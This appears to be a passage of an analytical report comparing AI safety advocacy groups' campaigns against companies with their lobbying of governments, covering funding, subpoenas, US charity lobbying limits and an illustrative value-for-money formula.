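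| Common Sense Media | Both, on children's safety | Tens of millions of dollars a year for all its work | Joint ballot proposal with OpenAI, January 2026 |

### How lopsided is the split?

These figures are too patchy to total, but they can give a rough range. The low estimate of spending on companies counts the $50,000 that The Midas Project had and the $119,000 it wanted. The high estimate assumes that it has since grown to ten times that size, and that the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and others spend another $2 million a year on grading and pressuring companies. Both estimates use Public First Action's $15 million as the spending on governments.

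| Estimate | Spent on companies | Spent on governments | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.17 million | $15 million | 1% |
| High | $3.7 million | $15 million | 20% |

Most of the high estimate is guesswork. Public First Action may also spread its $15 million over more than a year, which would raise the share spent on targeting companies. But the government column leaves out ControlAI, Encode, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute's policy work, so that share is probably well below 20%. Neither estimate counts volunteers' time, which matters more for marches and boycotts than for lobbying.

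The staff figures are an even weaker sample of the movement, because they cover only five people, counted in different years. The Midas Project had one full-time employee, Encode had three, and ControlAI has one person in Canada. One of the five worked mainly on companies.

The gap exists partly because funders are nervous. Johnston wrote that some institutions found his work hard to support because it was so adversarial that it exposed them to legal and reputational risk. A foundation that also wants good relations with AI companies has reason to prefer a policy group.

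Advocacy groups' efforts on both routes are small compared with the industry's. Anthropic alone spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports another spike in lobbying spending in the third quarter.

### Why ControlAI goes to legislators

ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence, which no company can grant. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour say the most natural approach is to help governments and the public understand the risk and act on it. They estimate that about $50 million a year would give ControlAI a real chance of winning a ban within a few years.

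The strategy depends on Alfour's (2026) claim, in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, that most legislators have never heard that AI might cause human extinction. In Alfour's view, other policy groups assume that legislators need persuading, so they worry too much about looking respectable and avoid the subject.

ControlAI's work in Canada gives this some support. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, describes running it as a "one-man army" and briefing more than 135 legislators for at least half an hour each since July 2025. They make up about three in ten members of the Canadian Parliament. More than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support ControlAI's statement.

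Politicians risk little by signing, though, and Canada hasn't banned anything. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the group's British work with eight other UK campaigns on how quickly they recruited supporters, their staff numbers and their starting advantages. It concludes that more funding for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective options for people who take the risk of extinction seriously. But the comparison mainly measures recruitment, and a campaign can recruit many politicians without changing a law. One of the eight, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, helped win Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI's campaign has so far led to two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres in an emergency.

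The group's estimate of its own chances is weaker evidence. A commenter on the forum version of its plan, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, thought the plan was reasonable but complained that the 10% rested on a footnote saying the probabilities came "mostly" from "gut feeling".

ControlAI adopted its current plan in March 2025. Before that, according to Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI Past Campaigns*, it campaigned in October 2023 to stop governments from endorsing companies' safety frameworks at the Bletchley summit, then campaigned against exempting large models from the EU AI Act, and then spent six months campaigning on deepfakes.

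### Other reasons for choosing a target

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that drafted a model federal law, argued in a 2025 series on LessWrong that the movement was doing too much research and too little advocacy. It estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. The group thought the main problem was already well understood, namely that a chief executive who releases a model early gets much of the profit but bears little of the harm if something goes wrong. It argued that changing this would take political work more than further research.

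The Center for AI Policy estimated that complying with its proposed law would cost the industry about $1 billion a year, or less than 1% of revenue. One reader replied that developers would adopt good safety research anyway, because unsafe AI is bad for business, so funding research might be easier than out-lobbying a very rich industry. That argument is stronger for cheap safety measures than for ones that delay a product. The series doesn't settle which target advocates should choose, because its definition of advocacy also includes boycotts and lawsuits. The center ran out of money and closed that year.

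In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute is sceptical of both routes if they rely only on experts and officials. It recommends a "zero trust" policy that sets firm legal limits on harmful uses of AI and does not rely on companies to evaluate themselves. But it thinks government action will fall short without grassroots political power, and calls worker organising the clearest way to build it. It also wants campaigners to focus on wages, prices and data centres, because these affect people who may never think about frontier models.

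Hollywood's writers' union won limits on how employers use AI in 2023, after a strike of almost five months. It is less clear that unions outside AI companies could influence how developers train their models, since their members don't do that work. Researchers at the developers do, but few belong to a union.

PauseAI targets both companies and governments because it expects each effort to help the other. Campaigners for a pause argued in 2023 that public worry would give politicians support against the industry's lobbyists and make companies more willing to let outsiders test their models. They chose "pause" partly because it is short and hard to misinterpret. It also puts the burden on companies to show that their models are safe. They acknowledged the risk that one political party would adopt the slogan and the other would then reject it.

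Encode and its partners had more practical reasons to back a bill. They wanted to require every large developer to do what some were already doing voluntarily. One sponsor, Economic Security California Action, also wanted a public computing cluster, which both SB 1047 and SB 53 included.

The Future of Life Institute's grades of AI companies can support both approaches, because job candidates can use them to compare employers and legislators can use them to argue for a law. The institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre also helped start the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Its more than 50 member organisations plan to coordinate policy and increase demand for better AI products.

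### From demanding a policy to enforcing a law

The Midas Project's first campaign asked Cognition to test for dangerous capabilities. Johnston counted the company's acceptable use policy as a response, but he admitted to donors that the group had a weak record on its main goals. He thought companies would ignore a campaign until it reached a critical mass, and said that if the group showed no clear impact, he would consider closing it or changing its strategy.

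SB 53 gave a group of that size another way to pressure a company. In 2024 Johnston had to persuade a developer to write a safety policy and make it damaging to refuse. Now he can start from the policy the law already requires. As he told Forlini, companies choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it". His staff can compare a company's framework with its safety reports without organising a boycott first.

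This work still depends on the attorney general to enforce SB 53. Watchdog groups can report a company that breaks its safety commitments, but they can't use the law to demand stronger commitments.

Critics of OpenAI's restructuring have made a similar shift. The *OpenAI Report Card* grades the company on its 2025 agreement with California's attorney general. Few company promises have deadlines, but this agreement gave the nonprofit a year to add a director who didn't also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. Only two of its 11 directors now sit on the nonprofit board alone, so the report card concludes that OpenAI met the agreement's minimum requirement but not its intent.

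Other groups have gone to court. The lawyers in the November 2026 suit by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners include Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

### Good cop, bad cop

Animal advocates often divide the work between groups. Compassion in World Farming offers companies friendly advice, while The Humane League is willing to campaign against them. The threat of a campaign makes the advice more attractive, and the friendly group gives companies a way to end the dispute.

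Some advocacy groups work with AI companies. METR tests models with developers' cooperation. Common Sense Media has worked with OpenAI since 2024, and in January 2026 the two merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure on children and chatbots. The Midas Project, PauseAI and Stop the AI Race are more confrontational.

But these groups don't work together the way animal advocacy groups do, mainly because they want different things. A restaurant that adopts a cage-free policy can expect to satisfy both the friendly group and the hostile one, but a developer that gives METR more access will still face marches for a pause. The arrangement would work better if the groups first agreed on one demand.

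Pressure can also reward the wrong behaviour. Johnston warned in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* that companies may learn to improve their image instead of their conduct. His example was an advertising campaign against safety frameworks that singled out particular AI developers. If campaigners attack the companies that disclose the most, those companies have a reason to disclose less. Johnston also worried that his own work might turn AI companies' staff against safety. That would be a serious loss, because employees have been among the most effective sources of pressure.

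### Subpoenas and other costs of criticising a company

In 2025, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofit critics, including Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy delivered his subpoena at home while he was having dinner. In it, OpenAI also requested Encode's private communications about SB 53, a bill Encode was then trying to get enacted.

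OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether Musk was involved. It had some grounds to ask, since Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case and Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But Encode and The Midas Project said they had no funding from Musk, and OpenAI's stated reason doesn't explain the request about SB 53 well.

Answering a subpoena takes a three-person group away from its other work, while the expense is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Johnston said the dispute also made insurers unwilling to cover his group. Being uninsured may do more lasting damage than the legal work, because it makes it riskier for a watchdog to accuse a company of wrongdoing.

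The industry's political allies also investigate advocates. The Midas Project found that Leading the Future was behind a fake news site, according to Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026). The site used AI bots posing as reporters to look for damaging information about watchdogs and safety advocates. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, so it is not a neutral source.

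Advocates' funding attracts criticism too. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. Anthropic itself gave Public First Action $20 million in early 2026. A group that accepts Anthropic's money would find it awkward to campaign against the company, though the money doesn't make its warnings false. The Midas Project refuses money from the companies it monitors and from their leaders, which protects its independence and helps explain why it is small.

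### How much lobbying can a charity do?

US charities can lose their tax-exempt status if they lobby too much. By default, lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of what they do, which is a vague limit. Most charities can instead choose a clearer test that lets them spend up to 20% of the first $500,000 of their annual spending on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, to a maximum of $1 million.

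| Charity's yearly spending | Most it can spend on lobbying | Share |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $30,000 | 20% |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | 15% |
| $10 million | $650,000 | 6.5% |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |

American charities can spend only a quarter of their lobbying allowance on urging the public to contact legislators. A charity with a budget of $50 million a year, the amount ControlAI wants, could therefore spend at most $250,000 of it on these appeals.

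The limits apply only to attempts to influence legislation. A charity can spend as much as it likes on pressing a company to publish a safety report or telling an attorney general that a company has broken the law, so the Midas Project's move into enforcement doesn't count toward its lobbying limit.

Groups that want to lobby more can set up a different kind of nonprofit, called a 501(c)(4) after its section of the tax code. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action are examples. A 501(c)(4) can lobby without a fixed limit, but donations to it aren't tax-deductible, so the money is harder to raise.

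### Comparing value for money

A group choosing between the routes could use a simple formula:

**Value per $1 million = chance of success × strength × reach × years in force ÷ cost in millions of dollars**

Strength is the share of the original demand that remains after dilution, and a reach of 0.2 means one company out of five. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Demand and route | Chance | Strength | Reach | Years | Cost | Value per $1 million |
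|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, one company | 50% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | $0.2 million | 0.5 |
| Disclosure, law | 30% | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | $2 million | 0.375 |
| Slowdown, one company | 2% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | $1 million | 0.001 |
| Slowdown, law | 2% | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | $20 million | 0.002 |

For disclosure, the company campaign is slightly better value because it is so cheap. The law becomes better value if the company keeps its promise for less than a year and a half instead of two years. The two are about equal if the law's chance of passing rises from 30% to 40%.

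For a slowdown, the law is twice as good, but that advantage disappears if its chance of passing is 1% instead of 2%. Nobody can estimate such small chances that precisely. The formula may also overstate the effect of the company campaign, since in the AI Futures Project's model, the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay was only about 6% of its length. If the company's reach is 0.06 instead of 0.2, the law is nearly seven times as good.

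The score for ControlAI's plan depends heavily on a guess about its chance of success. If the group spends $50 million a year for four years, and a complete ban would cover every developer for ten years, a 10% chance of success gives the plan a score of 0.005, higher than either slowdown campaign in the table. A 2% chance gives it 0.001, the same as pressing one company.

The scores for disclosure and slowdown aren't directly comparable, since a year of slower development may be worth much more than a year of published reports. With these numbers, a donor would choose the slowdown law over the company disclosure campaign only if they valued a year of slower development at least 250 times as much as a year of reports. A donor who expects AI to cause human extinction could easily value it that highly, but one mainly worried about fraud or bias probably wouldn't.

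The formula also assumes that a small donation buys a small share of a result. In practice, a group with $150,000 can't run a $2 million campaign for a law on its own, though it can join a coalition that runs one. A campaign targeting a company has a minimum size too, as Johnston found with Cognition.
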